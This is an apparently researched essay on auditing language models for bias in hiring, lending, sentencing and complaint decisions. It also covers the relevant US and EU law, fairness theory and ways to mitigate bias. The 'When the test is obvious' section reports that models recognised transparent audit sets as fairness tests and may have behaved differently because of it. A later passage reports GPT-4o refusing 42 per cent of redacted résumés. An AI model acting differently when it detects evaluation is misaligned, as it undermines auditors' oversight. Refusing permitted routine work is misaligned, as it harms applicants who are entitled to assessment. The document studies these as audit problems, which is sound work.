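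In Rozado's test of older models, the order of the applicants clearly affected the choice more than their gender did, but the two effects harm people differently. If the software shuffles the applicants each time, a preference for the first one favours nobody in the long run, whereas a preference for men counts against a woman every time she applies.

Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment also can't show how demographic effects compare with the effects of a hobby or a neighbourhood, because the sets that varied only those details always ended in a tie.

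One of their checks shows how easily an audit can produce a false result. They reworded the instructions for the job ratings to see whether the results changed. Their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. As a result, Black names appeared to lower an application's rating by 0.32 points under the new wording. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01. An auditor who tests only a sample of name and application combinations should check that each group's names appear on equally strong applications.

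### When the test is obvious

An audit can miss even the bias it is looking for if the model treats an obvious test differently from real work. In Vohra and Ravikiran's transparent sets, the same application appeared four times under names that signalled four different races. The models declared a tie every time. In a new session, the researchers showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request was for. Given five options, the models always picked a test of fairness or demographic bias. When they answered in their own words, they described 89 per cent of the transparent sets this way.

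The models may have been reacting to the repetition rather than to race. They also described, in their own words, 89 per cent of the sets that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood as fairness tests. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models declared ties because they treated the sets as possible tests or because the applications were otherwise identical.

The researchers also made disguised sets by mixing applications of different quality. Each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position, so the researchers could still estimate the effect of race over many sets. When the models chose from the five options, they called 70 per cent of these sets fairness tests. But they also chose that answer for 74 per cent of similar sets that compared no demographic groups, so the list of options had probably suggested it. When the models answered in their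 own words, they described only 2 per cent of the disguised sets as fairness tests.

Disguising what an audit tests can change its result. Lukk had 14 models divide $10,000 among several people asking for financial help. When the requests differed only in names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the disparity between racial groups was $36. When the requests also described different situations, the disparity was $121. An auditor who shows a model only near-identical people side by side could therefore underestimate its bias.

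Lukk also found that the direction of the bias depended on the format. The models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time, but penalized some groups when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran designed their study to test for this reversal, and did not find it in hiring, lending or emergency care.

In Lukk's experiment, the stated reason for needing money had roughly ten times as large an effect as demographic details. For example, the models treated people who had lost a job because of weak sales more favourably than people who had lost one because of drinking. An audit of race and gender would not measure this preference. That omission is a problem only if the reason is irrelevant to the decision, and a charity might share the preference and want the model to apply it.

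### Sixty-five details in Chinese criminal cases

The broadest comparison of demographic and other cues comes from Hu and colleagues. They tested 65 details by changing one sentence at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, for example from "Defendant is male" to "Defendant is female". Sixteen models, released between January 2024 and January 2025, then decided the prison sentence. The researchers left out cases where the law makes a detail relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

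The table shows how five of the changes affected the length of the sentence in two of the models, calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Change | GLM-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is female, not male | −2.8% | +11.4% |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority, not Han Chinese | +1.7% | −11.8% |
| Judge has no savings, not a million yuan | +7.3% | +12.4% |
| High court hears the case, not a primary court | +7.1% | +2.7% |
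| Court is in a rural area, not an urban one | −4.5% | −2.9% |

An audit limited to the defendant's sex and ethnicity would have found two of the largest effects in Gemini 1.5 Flash. In GLM-4, it would have found two small effects and missed several larger ones. The share of the average effect that such an audit misses therefore depends on the model.

Hu and colleagues report that demographic details caused notably more bias than other details. This offers only limited reassurance about protected-attribute audits, because the study's demographic category is much wider than the groups such an audit compares. It contains 49 of the 65 details, including the wealth of everyone involved and the traits of the victim, the defence lawyer, the prosecutor and the judge. The other 16 include the time of the crime and whether the court broadcast the trial online.

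A category with 49 details will produce more statistically significant results than one with 16, even if both kinds of detail matter equally often. In the detailed results for six of the models, demographic details were significant 47 per cent of the time and the others 41 per cent, at a threshold of 0.1. In three of those models, the other details had the higher rate. Demographic details also had more chances to reach the threshold, because many had several alternatives. For religion, for example, the researchers compared three faiths with atheism.

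Some of the effects may not be errors, and others may not matter in practice. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model could reasonably treat the level of the court as a sign of how serious the crime was. A judge's savings are plainly irrelevant to the sentence, but a real case file would not mention them. To estimate how much of the average effect an audit misses in practice, a tester would need to know how often each cue appears in real files and how far it shifts the decision.

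### Decisions that change while the averages stay the same

The claim that audits miss most of the changed decisions has better support. Priest had two models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles, which combined two ages, three settings (city, suburb and countryside), two levels of education and three levels of social status. The main test used 72,000 versions of 1,000 complaints. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev then chose between no action, a correction without payment, and a payment.

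Older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly better remedies. GPT-4o-mini showed the largest difference in payment rates, 0.47 percentage points between the styles of college and high-school graduates. The impact ratio, the measure used in New York audits, was 0.947. US regulators generally treat a difference in selection rates as a warning sign when the ratio is below 0.8.

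Individual complaints were much less stable:

| System | Pairs of styles with different decisions about payment | Complaints where at least one style changed the decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

The largest group gap is about an eighth of GPT-4o-mini's 3.8 per cent. The comparison is rough because the 3.8 per cent covers pairs of all 36 styles, but most of the changes must have cancelled out in the group averages. An auditor who compared only those averages would have missed that the payment decision for one complaint in seven depended on which version the model was given.

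Priest's positive controls show that the systems responded to the facts. In one control, he multiplied every dollar amount in a complaint by ten and changed nothing else, and the two GPT models awarded payments 6 to 12 percentage points more often.

Accidental changes of fact don't seem to explain much of the instability either. Removing the rewrites that Priest's checking models had flagged made little difference to GPT-4o-mini's results, and lowered the rate at which Jev's payment decisions differed only from 3.3 to 3.0 per cent. But this check covered only 40 complaints, so the true reduction for Jev could be much larger.

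Random variation may explain more of the changes. When Jev received identical text twice, its most likely remedy changed 2.5 per cent of the time. When Priest resubmitted identical texts to GPT-4o-mini on a later day, the model gave a different remedy in 2.8 per cent of cases. Some of the payment decisions would have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. But a tester can't subtract these rates from the payment figures in the table, because the rates include switches between no action and a correction without payment.

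Comparing group averages therefore misses most of the changed decisions in these three systems, but not all of those changes come from incidental attributes. To find out how many do, an auditor would have to measure the noise floor for the payment decision itself.

### Why 1.6 per cent does not mean that audits miss 98 per cent

Priest also estimated where the variation in Jev's answers came from. Each complaint had 432 versions, one for each combination of 36 styles, two rewriting models and six orders of the three possible remedies. Jev gave a probability of payment for every version, and Priest divided the variance of these probabilities within each complaint among its sources.

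| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Social style, where the effect appeared with both rewriting models | 1.6% |
| Which model rewrote the complaint | 47% |
| Wording of the individual rewrite | 39% |
| Order of the remedies and random variation | 12% |

There are several reasons not to read the first row as the share of the problem that an audit can detect, or to conclude from it that audits miss the other 98 per cent.

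The 47 per cent reflects how two models rewrite complaints. This share would differ with other rewriting models and might be much smaller in real use, where complainants write their own complaints or choose their own tools. The 12 per cent doesn't come from the complaint's text. The 39 per cent is mostly ordinary differences in wording, but it could also include effects of social style that appeared with only one of the rewriting models. Priest's design can't separate those effects from the ordinary differences.

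Shares of variance also make small effects look even smaller, because variance is based on squared differences. A source that accounts for 1.6 per cent of the variance has a standard deviation, or typical effect size, of about 13 per cent of the total standard deviation.

The 36 styles don't correspond to protected groups either. US anti-discrimination law generally protects only one of the four traits Priest varied, age, so an audit of protected attributes would cover only part of the 1.6 per cent. But Priest didn't vary race or gender, and including them could have increased the share that such an audit covers. His estimate also concerns one system's probabilities, not the payments people receive.

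The variance figures support a narrower conclusion, that the social style a complaint imitates barely helps predict how far a rewrite will move Jev's answer. When the two rewriting models wrote the same complaint in the same social style, an average of 9.1 percentage points of Jev's probability moved from one remedy to another, compared with 9.2 when the styles differed.

### The case that group audits catch the most important harm

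A defender of group audits could argue that several incidental cues are proxies for groups, such as GPT-4o-mini's preference for college-educated writing. On a scale with successive remedies one step apart, the gap was 0.032 steps. Priest's statistical analysis linked 0.014 of this to vocabulary, grammar and politeness, 0.010 to how well the complaint was organized, and only 0.002 to its content. The gap was 0.053 steps where Jev could recognize the intended level of education and 0.009 where the style was ambiguous.

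An audit could detect this preference by comparing the remedies given to real complainants with different levels of education, without testing grammar or vocabulary. Asking the model to identify each writer's education would not be enough. GPT-4o-mini labelled 92 per cent of all the versions as college-educated writing, although half imitated high-school graduates, and its decisions still shifted with the style.

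The reply holds only for the groups that an audit compares, and New York's audit does not compare levels of education. The audit can also miss differences between the groups it does compare, because the city allows an auditor to combine data from employers who hired for different kinds of jobs. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for sales jobs. The impact ratio is 0.67 for each kind of job, but 1.00 when the auditor combines them. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study in which tools that could pass bias audits still discriminated by race and role.

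The defender's other argument is that small group gaps add up, while random changes cancel out. Let *g* be the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and *f* the share of decisions that irrelevant details change, equally often in each direction. Over *N* independent decisions:

expected loss from the group gap = *N* × *g*

typical net gain or loss from the random changes = √(*N* × *f*)

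Suppose the gap is 0.5 percentage points and irrelevant details change 5 per cent of decisions. Over 100,000 decisions about members of the disadvantaged group, the gap means about 500 fewer favourable decisions. Irrelevant details change about 5,000 decisions, but the gains and losses nearly cancel, typically leaving the group with about 70 more or fewer favourable decisions. The gap's net effect on the group as a whole is therefore about seven times as large.

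For one person, by contrast, random changes matter more than the gap. Over ten decisions, the gap reduces a group member's favourable decisions by an average of 0.05, while random changes typically produce a net gain or loss of about 0.7. The two effects become equal only after 2,000 decisions, far more than anyone is likely to face.

The cancellation also depends on the changes being independent. An applicant may send the same résumé to fifty employers who all use the same model. If the model scores résumés lower when they use that template, the applicant is at a disadvantage every time. Other people may gain from their templates, so the average stays the same, but that doesn't help this applicant. An audit by sex or race would not show the pattern unless the template was more common in one group.

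Some harms are also more serious than others. Losing a small refund matters less than missing out on intensive care, and a wrong rejection is worse than one that would have been right anyway. Priest's study has no record of which remedy each complaint deserved, so it can't show how many of the changed decisions were mistakes. He also warns that the ratio between group gaps and individual instability does not show which does more harm. None of these studies tested whether audits miss most of the harm, which would require following real decisions, establishing which ones were wrong because of an irrelevant detail, and finding out how much each mistake harmed the person.

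## Judging whether reliance on a cue is unlawful or unfair

A paired test can show that a model rejects more loan applications when the applicants write casually, but not that the lender has broken the law. Whether the lender has depends on the country, the kind of decision and, in most cases, whether casual writing is more common in a legally protected group. Cues such as a résumé's template or its place in the prompt often have no such link, so a private employer can generally rely on them without breaking anti-discrimination law, even if they are irrelevant to the job. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether relying on such cues is unfair even when it is lawful.

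### Closed lists and open lists

US federal law lists the grounds on which it forbids discrimination. For employment, the main statutes cover race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information. For credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. It also protects people who receive public assistance and people who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. Courts can't add other grounds to these lists, such as using an Android phone.

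The lists of protected grounds in European human rights law are open-ended. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights names sex, race, language, religion and several other grounds, then adds "other status". The European Court of Human Rights has accepted place of residence as such a status. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" the ones it names, which include property and birth.

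The open lists in Article 14 and the Charter help only some claimants. Article 14 applies only to claims against a state, not a bank, and only if the case falls within the scope of another Convention right, such as respect for family life. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. A benefits office that uses a language model is therefore more exposed to these claims than a private employer. Under both, the defendant can also try to justify the difference in treatment.

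Private employers in the EU mostly have to follow equality directives, which prohibit discrimination only on the grounds they list. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, reviews cases in which the European Court of Justice declined to add grounds. The court held that obesity counts only if it amounts to a disability, and it refused to add chronic sickness.

In a third case, a pension scheme paid a surviving partner only if the couple had formalized their relationship before the scheme member turned 60. The claimant couldn't have met this condition, because the law did not yet allow him and his male partner to form a civil partnership. The court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation taken separately, and refused to recognize a new category that combined them. Wachter concludes that the court is very unlikely to protect groups such as dog owners or video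 gamers.

### How an unlisted cue can come within the law

Relying on an unlisted cue can still be unlawful if it disadvantages a listed group. US law calls this *disparate impact*, and EU law calls it *indirect discrimination*. In the leading US case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded more Black than White applicants, and the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even if the company had not intended to discriminate.

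A disparate-impact claim under US employment law has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice puts a protected group at a substantial disadvantage.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice that does less harm.

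EU law works similarly. The claimant has to show that a neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and the employer can then try to justify the criterion as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

An employer would struggle to justify a truly incidental cue at the second step, since it can't show that a résumé's template is related to the job. But many claims would fail at the first. If a cue affects two groups equally, the gap it creates between them is:

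gap between groups = average effect of the cue × difference in how common the cue is

In Arcuschin and colleagues' test, casual wording lowered Gemma 3 27B's approval rate by 4.4 percentage points. Suppose 50 per cent of one group's applicants write casually, compared with 30 per cent of another's. The gap in approval rates would be 4.4 × 0.20, or about 0.9 points. If the model approves about half of all applications, the impact ratio would be about 0.98, far above the warning level of 0.8.

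A claim is more promising when the cue is closely tied to a protected group. Spelling errors are an example, because dyslexia often causes them and can count as a disability. US disability law also covers selection criteria that tend to screen out an individual with a disability, so the claimant may not need group statistics.

The table summarizes the position in late 2026 for employers and for most US lenders.

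| Law | Cue has no link to a protected group | Cue disadvantages a protected group unintentionally | Decision-maker uses the cue in order to disadvantage the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment law | Lawful | Unlawful if the effect is large enough and the employer can't justify it | Unlawful |
| US credit law, under the 2026 rule | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| EU equality directives | Lawful | Unlawful if the disadvantage is large enough and the employer can't justify it | Unlawful |

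### The 2026 change to US credit law

Until 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, said that Congress had intended disparate-impact claims to apply to credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed this in April 2026 with a new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. Under the new rule, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic.

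The CFPB's main argument is that the credit statute has no language about the effects of an action. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the main employment statute, the age discrimination statute and the Fair Housing Act because each contains such language. The CFPB also worries that the threat of these claims would lead lenders to take race or sex into account when designing their policies.

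Opponents point out that committee reports from the 1970s show that Congress wanted courts to look at effects. The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it.

The rule's effective date was July 21, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued over the rule in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) reports the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. It was the second suit against the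 rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

If the rule survives, a lender whose model penalizes Android users wouldn't violate the credit statute just because Android users are more likely to belong to a racial minority, but it would if it had chosen the device as a way to reject that minority. The case is harder if the lender discovers the disparity in an audit and keeps the cue because it is profitable, since US courts often distinguish knowing about an effect from intending it. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, and state laws may be stricter.

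An executive order from April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, so federal agencies are less likely to bring such cases against employers. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and rejected applicants can still sue.

### Duties that apply to any cue

Two federal statutes also require US lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit, as Schmidt and Stephens explain. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The 2026 rule left this duty in place.

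The duty applies whether or not a factor is on a list. If an applicant's tone was a principal reason for a refusal, the lender has to say so. Copying the model's written reasoning into the letter may not be enough, because the reasoning can omit the tone, as Gemma's did when it rejected the casually worded application for a vacation loan.

But a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A cue that shifts approvals by a few percentage points will also rarely be a principal reason. In the vacation case, the purpose of the loan could have been the main reason, even if the tone changed the decision.

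An accurate reason may also be of little use to the applicant, as in Schmidt and Stephens' example of the email address. They contrast it with a series of overdrafts. Overdrafts don't directly cause default either, but a customer can connect them to financial trouble and do something about them.

The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself. It classes as high-risk most systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, decide on essential public benefits or triage emergency patients. Providers have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law, so this duty is tied to the existing lists of protected characteristics. They also have to make the system accurate and robust, whether or not a protected group is affected. A model that changes its choice when two résumés swap places is arguably not robust.

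The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above, so anyone relying on them will need to check which date applies.

### Wachter's case for protecting new groups

Wachter argues that anti-discrimination law should also protect *algorithmic groups*, the groups into which software sorts people. These range from groups that are easy to understand, such as dog owners, to groups with no ordinary description, such as people who move a computer mouse in a certain way. Her examples include Dutch insurers that charge more for flats with certain number and letter combinations in their address, such as 4A, and job applicants who do better if they apply using the Chrome browser.

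Wachter starts from the law's concern with immutable characteristics. People can't choose their race or age, so a decision based on either takes away their control over their prospects. She argues that software can also take away this control by using characteristics that are not fixed by nature, and calls this *artificial immutability*. It has five sources, which the table illustrates with examples of automated decisions.

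| Source | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | People can't find out what counts | An applicant doesn't know that the model receives the device type |
| Vagueness | People know what counts, but not what would improve their chances | A lender mentions writing style but not which style it prefers |
| Instability | The criteria change or give unpredictable results | An update reverses a model's preference for formal prose |
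| Involuntariness and invisibility | The software measures things that people don't control or notice | Interview software tracks eye movements |
| Lack of a social concept | The group has no meaning in ordinary life | A model favours people whose names are a single token |

Wachter argues that good criteria are stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and connected to the decision by evidence or at least by intuition. For example, university applicants know that grades matter and can work to improve them. Transparency alone wouldn't be enough, because knowing that interview software tracks eye movements doesn't give applicants control over their eyes.

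The theory explains why a hidden cue can be unfair even if it is easy to change. An applicant could rewrite a casual letter in ten minutes, but has no reason to do so without knowing that the tone matters. The theory also explains why a position effect is unfair, since applicants can't choose their place in the prompt.

But Wachter accepts that a criterion isn't unfair just because people can't control it. Airlines have good reason to test pilots' eyesight, for example, even though pilots can't choose it. The theory can identify cues that need a justification, but someone still has to decide whether each cue has one.

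Wachter also notes that discrimination claims usually need a *comparator*, someone in a similar situation who was treated better. She argues that a comparator is hard to find when software forms groups that nobody recognizes. Once a tester has identified a cue, a counterfactual pair largely solves this problem, because the comparator is the same application with the cue changed. The claimant would still need a law that forbids relying on that cue.

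### The objection from subordination

Many legal scholars think anti-discrimination law exists to end the subordination of groups that society has mistreated. As Wachter describes it, Patrick Shin's view is that the protected groups have only a history of significant injustice and prejudice in common. Android users have no such history as a group. Everyone also belongs to countless algorithmic groups, so a law that protected all of them would let almost anyone challenge almost any refusal.

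Wachter largely accepts that algorithmic groups don't fit the traditional reasons for protection, but argues that the harm is the same. A person denied a loan because of their phone loses access to the same things as a person denied one because of prejudice.

This reply leaves out part of the harm. A Black applicant whom a lender rejects because of race is also insulted, and may have faced similar treatment from schools, landlords and employers, while an applicant rejected for using an Android phone loses only the loan. The subordination argument is therefore a good reason not to put phones on the same list as race, but it doesn't make it fair to refuse someone a loan because of their phone.

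Some versions of the argument could protect new groups. Iyiola Solanke bases protection on stigma, which could cover people with tattoos. Tarunabh Khaitan looks for substantial and lasting disadvantage, usually in more than one area of life, but does not require a long history of it. Owners of a particular phone would not meet his test today, but they might if employers, lenders and insurers all adopted models that penalized that phone.

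Past injustice can also make it wrong to use an accurate cue. Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argues that decision-makers should avoid adding to earlier wrongs. For example, she thinks insurers should not hold past domestic abuse against a victim, even if it predicts health costs. A similar argument could apply to applicants who write poorly because the state gave them bad schools, but not to applicants whose résumés happen to come last in a prompt.

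### Definitions of fairness that need no list

Computer scientists have tried to define fairness without naming any groups. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed *individual fairness*, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here, x and y are two people, and M(x) and M(y) are the probabilities of each possible decision about them. D measures how far apart those probabilities are, and d measures how different the people are in ways that matter for the decision. For a loan, D can be the difference between the two probabilities of approval. If d is 0.05, those probabilities may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

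The definition covers any cue, including ones that nobody has thought of, but someone has to supply d, the measure of how different two people are. That person would have to decide, for example, how different an applicant with a high income and large debts is from one with a modest income and no debts. Dwork and colleagues assume that such a measure exists and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organization might provide it. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to construct one, and any choice reflects a view about what the decision should depend on.

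A tester who changes only one cue needs much less. If tone is irrelevant to a loan, the distance between the formal and casual versions of an application is zero, so both must have the same probability of approval. Gemma's average shift of 4.4 points violates that requirement. A lender could reply that people who write carefully also manage money carefully, and that the distance should be 0.05. The average shift would then be within the 5-point limit, although shifts for some applications could still exceed it. The dispute would then be about whether careful writing predicts repayment, which the lender can check against its records.

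Individual fairness doesn't guarantee that decisions are stable or good. The definition concerns probabilities, so a model that approves each version half the time satisfies it, even if one run approves the first version and rejects the second. A model that rejects everyone also satisfies it.

*Counterfactual fairness*, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from a named attribute. It asks whether the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group:

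P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected attribute, X is everything else known about the person, and U is the background factors that the attribute doesn't affect. Ŷ is the decision. The left side is the decision's probability with the person's actual attribute, a, and the right side is its probability if the attribute had been a′ instead.

To apply this definition, a tester needs a causal model of how race affects schools, jobs and prose. Swapping the name on a résumé isn't enough. If a person's race affected which school they attended, and the school affected how they write, the hypothetical version of that person with a different race would write differently too. A language model could ignore names and still violate the definition by rewarding a style that depends on schooling. The tester can't check the causal model directly, because nobody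 can observe the same person growing up as a member of another race.

Counterfactual fairness also can't find an unknown cue, because someone has to choose the attribute A before testing. If A is race, a model that always picks the first candidate in a randomly shuffled list passes, since race doesn't affect the order. Individual fairness rules out this preference for the first candidate if its measure of similarity ignores position.

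### When one arbitrary rule applies everywhere

Hellman and the philosopher Kathleen Creel argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody, but that the same arbitrary rule can become wrong when many organizations use it. Their argument has six steps:

1. A decision is arbitrary, in the sense that best fits people's complaints, when the method behind it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly.
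2. A lender owes applicants certain things, such as keeping its promises and not discriminating by race, but it has no duty to pursue its own profits efficiently.
3. A lender with a bad method may therefore lose money, but it doesn't wrong the good borrowers it rejects.
4. If many lenders use that method, or train their systems on the same data, the same people may fail everywhere.
5. Shutting someone out of a large share of jobs or loans does serious harm, so it needs a justification.
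6. An arbitrary method provides none, because it doesn't even serve the aims of the organizations that use it.

The second step is the most open to dispute. A rejected applicant might say that lenders should at least treat like cases alike. Creel and Hellman reply that two people are alike only in relation to some purpose. If the purpose is to find reliable borrowers, treating two reliable borrowers differently just means that the method serves that purpose badly, a complaint Creel and Hellman have already rejected.

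This reply is more convincing for a private lender than for a hospital. A hospital has a duty to base care on medical need, so if it gives intensive care to one of two equally sick patients because of how that patient writes, it wrongs the other, even if this happens only once. Wachter notes that public bodies also have a duty not to act irrationally or arbitrarily. A private employer can take on a similar duty by announcing its criteria. If it promises to judge only skills and experience, applicants who relied on that promise have a complaint when the résumé's template decides the outcome.

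The fourth step matters most for cues that follow a person from one application to the next, such as the spelling of their name, their writing style or their résumé template. When employers shuffle applicants randomly in the prompt, someone listed last by one employer may be listed first by another. When employers sort applicants by surname, the same person tends to land in a similar position each time.

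### Do different models reject the same people?

If employers used different models with unrelated biases, a person who failed with one might succeed with another. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested whether different models' decisions are correlated. They used ten open models from different companies, each with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They compared each model's base version, which has learned only to continue text, with its post-trained version, which has been trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers.

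The researchers generated ten pairs of candidates for each of 76 occupations and asked the models which candidate to call back. One candidate in each pair appeared in eight versions, covering every combination of Black or White, male or female, and younger or older. Each model judged each version 20 times, with the order of the two candidates reversed in half of those trials.

Post-training made the models better at choosing candidates whose qualifications matched the job, but it also made their decisions much more alike. The *systemic exclusion* rate, which measures how often the models consistently rejected the same candidate, rose from 5.6 per cent for the base models to 17.3 per cent for the post-trained ones. The post-trained rate ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups.

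Age accounted for most of this inequality. Post-trained models were 3.6 per cent less likely than base models to call back older applicants, and this shift appeared in eight of the ten models. Different companies therefore produced models with a similar bias, which supports Creel and Hellman's fourth step.

The 17.3 per cent doesn't show how many people arbitrary rules would exclude. Bone and colleagues think that shared judgments about skills, degrees and other qualifications explain much of the agreement. Some of the candidates whom the models consistently rejected may have been weaker. The rate could also be quite different in a real labour market, where an applicant competes with different people at each employer, because each candidate in the study faced the same rival in every model's test.

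The experiment also didn't vary any incidental attributes. Age, race and sex are on the lists, so the law already covers the main bias it found. Other experiments suggest that agreement between models depends on the cue. Tan and colleagues' 18 models largely favoured the same groups' languages and hobbies, and the larger models in Xu and colleagues' study all favoured their own résumé summaries over human ones. But studies of position effects found preferences in opposite directions. To find out whether a cue could exclude people across a market, a tester would have to make the same edits to the same résumés, run them through several models and check whether the same applicants lose each time.

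### Human inconsistency and lotteries

An employer could reply that human recruiters are arbitrary too. One might prefer applicants who like puns, and another might be harsher before lunch. A model that slightly favors formal prose could still be more consistent than the recruiters it replaces.

This is a good reply to someone who wants to hold a model to a higher standard than people for a single decision. It is a weaker defence of using one model everywhere, because different people have different quirks. Bone and colleagues cite a large experiment in which employers discriminated against Black applicants on average, but to very different degrees. An applicant who met a biased recruiter at one company could still find a fairer one elsewhere. Recruiters also share some prejudices, so replacing them with one model doesn't always make exclusion more widespread.

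The employer might add that choosing by chance can be fair, as when an employer draws lots among equally qualified applicants. Creel and Hellman agree, and suggest choosing at random among equally accurate models so that the same people aren't always rejected.

An applicant's chance of getting at least one interview depends on whether employers' decisions are independent. Suppose an applicant has a 30 per cent chance of an interview at each of ten companies. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one interview is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. The chance remains 30 per cent if a single random draw decides the outcome at all ten. A model that always penalizes a certain résumé template is like the single draw, because applying again with the same résumé doesn't give the applicant a new chance.

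A model's random variation is closer to a real lottery, but it is fair only if equally qualified applicants have equal chances. If formal prose raises the probability of approval from 50 to 60 per cent, the lottery favours formal writers. A lottery is also a poor way to choose between people whose claims differ. A patient who urgently needs intensive care should not be given the same chance of receiving it as one who doesn't.

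## Reducing a model's reliance on irrelevant cues

A deployer who finds that a model relies on an irrelevant cue can delete the cue, tell the model to ignore it, average the model's answers over several orderings of the prompt, or rewrite every case in one style. These remedies can be used with any commercial model. Retraining the model or editing its internal activations is harder because both require access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on race and gender, so the results are only a rough guide to how well the remedies work on cues such as tone or device.

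### Deleting the cue

If a lender's software gives the model the type of device an applicant used, the lender can remove that detail from the input. The device then has no direct effect on the decision, and the lender loses only whatever the device would have helped predict about repayment. Software can also remove differences between résumé templates by copying every résumé into one layout. Deletion doesn't work for tone, because the same words convey both the tone and the facts.

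Employers can automatically remove names from résumés before a model scores them. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models scored the versions with female names 0.16 points higher on average. A filter that replaced every name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gap.

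That result was almost guaranteed, because the versions differed only in the name, and removing it made them identical. It shows that the filter finds names, but not that the models would treat real men and women equally once their names were removed. When Gaebler and colleagues deleted names and pronouns from real applications, the gaps between groups hardly changed.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show that one line in an otherwise anonymous résumé can affect how models judge a candidate. When they added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates linked to Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. Colleges also differ in prestige, so race may not explain the whole preference.

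Deleting irrelevant details can also cause new problems. GPT-4o refused to assess 42 per cent of Hoffstedde and colleagues' redacted résumés, apparently because the placeholder set off its safety filter. If an employer's software treated a missing score as a rejection, all of those applicants would be rejected, which is a much larger problem than the small bias that the redaction was meant to remove.

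A deployer who doesn't know which details to delete could use Luo and colleagues' method, which is to delete whatever the model's explanation doesn't cite and ask the model again. They measured the correlation between each detail's influence on the answer and how often the explanation cited it. For quiz questions that included a remark about the user's preferred option, the correlation rose with this method from 0.27 to 0.87 in one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 in another.

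The gains were smaller on questions about social stereotypes. The number of hidden influences fell from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B, but did not fall for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which cited different details each time it answered. The method also keeps any improper cue that the model cites, and it can delete a relevant fact that the explanation omits. Each case needs several extra calls to a model.

### Telling the model to ignore the cue

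Deployers often try an instruction first because it takes only one sentence to write. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* tested several instructions on GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and made eight versions of each that varied the person's race and gender. They also wrote a blind version of each that mentioned neither.

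The table shows how far, on average, the models' answers were from their answers to the blind version, measured in log-odds. A shift of 1.34 raises a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to 79 per cent.

| What the prompt added to the case | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender only | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore race and gender" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "What would you decide if you didn't know?" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
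| A redacted copy, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

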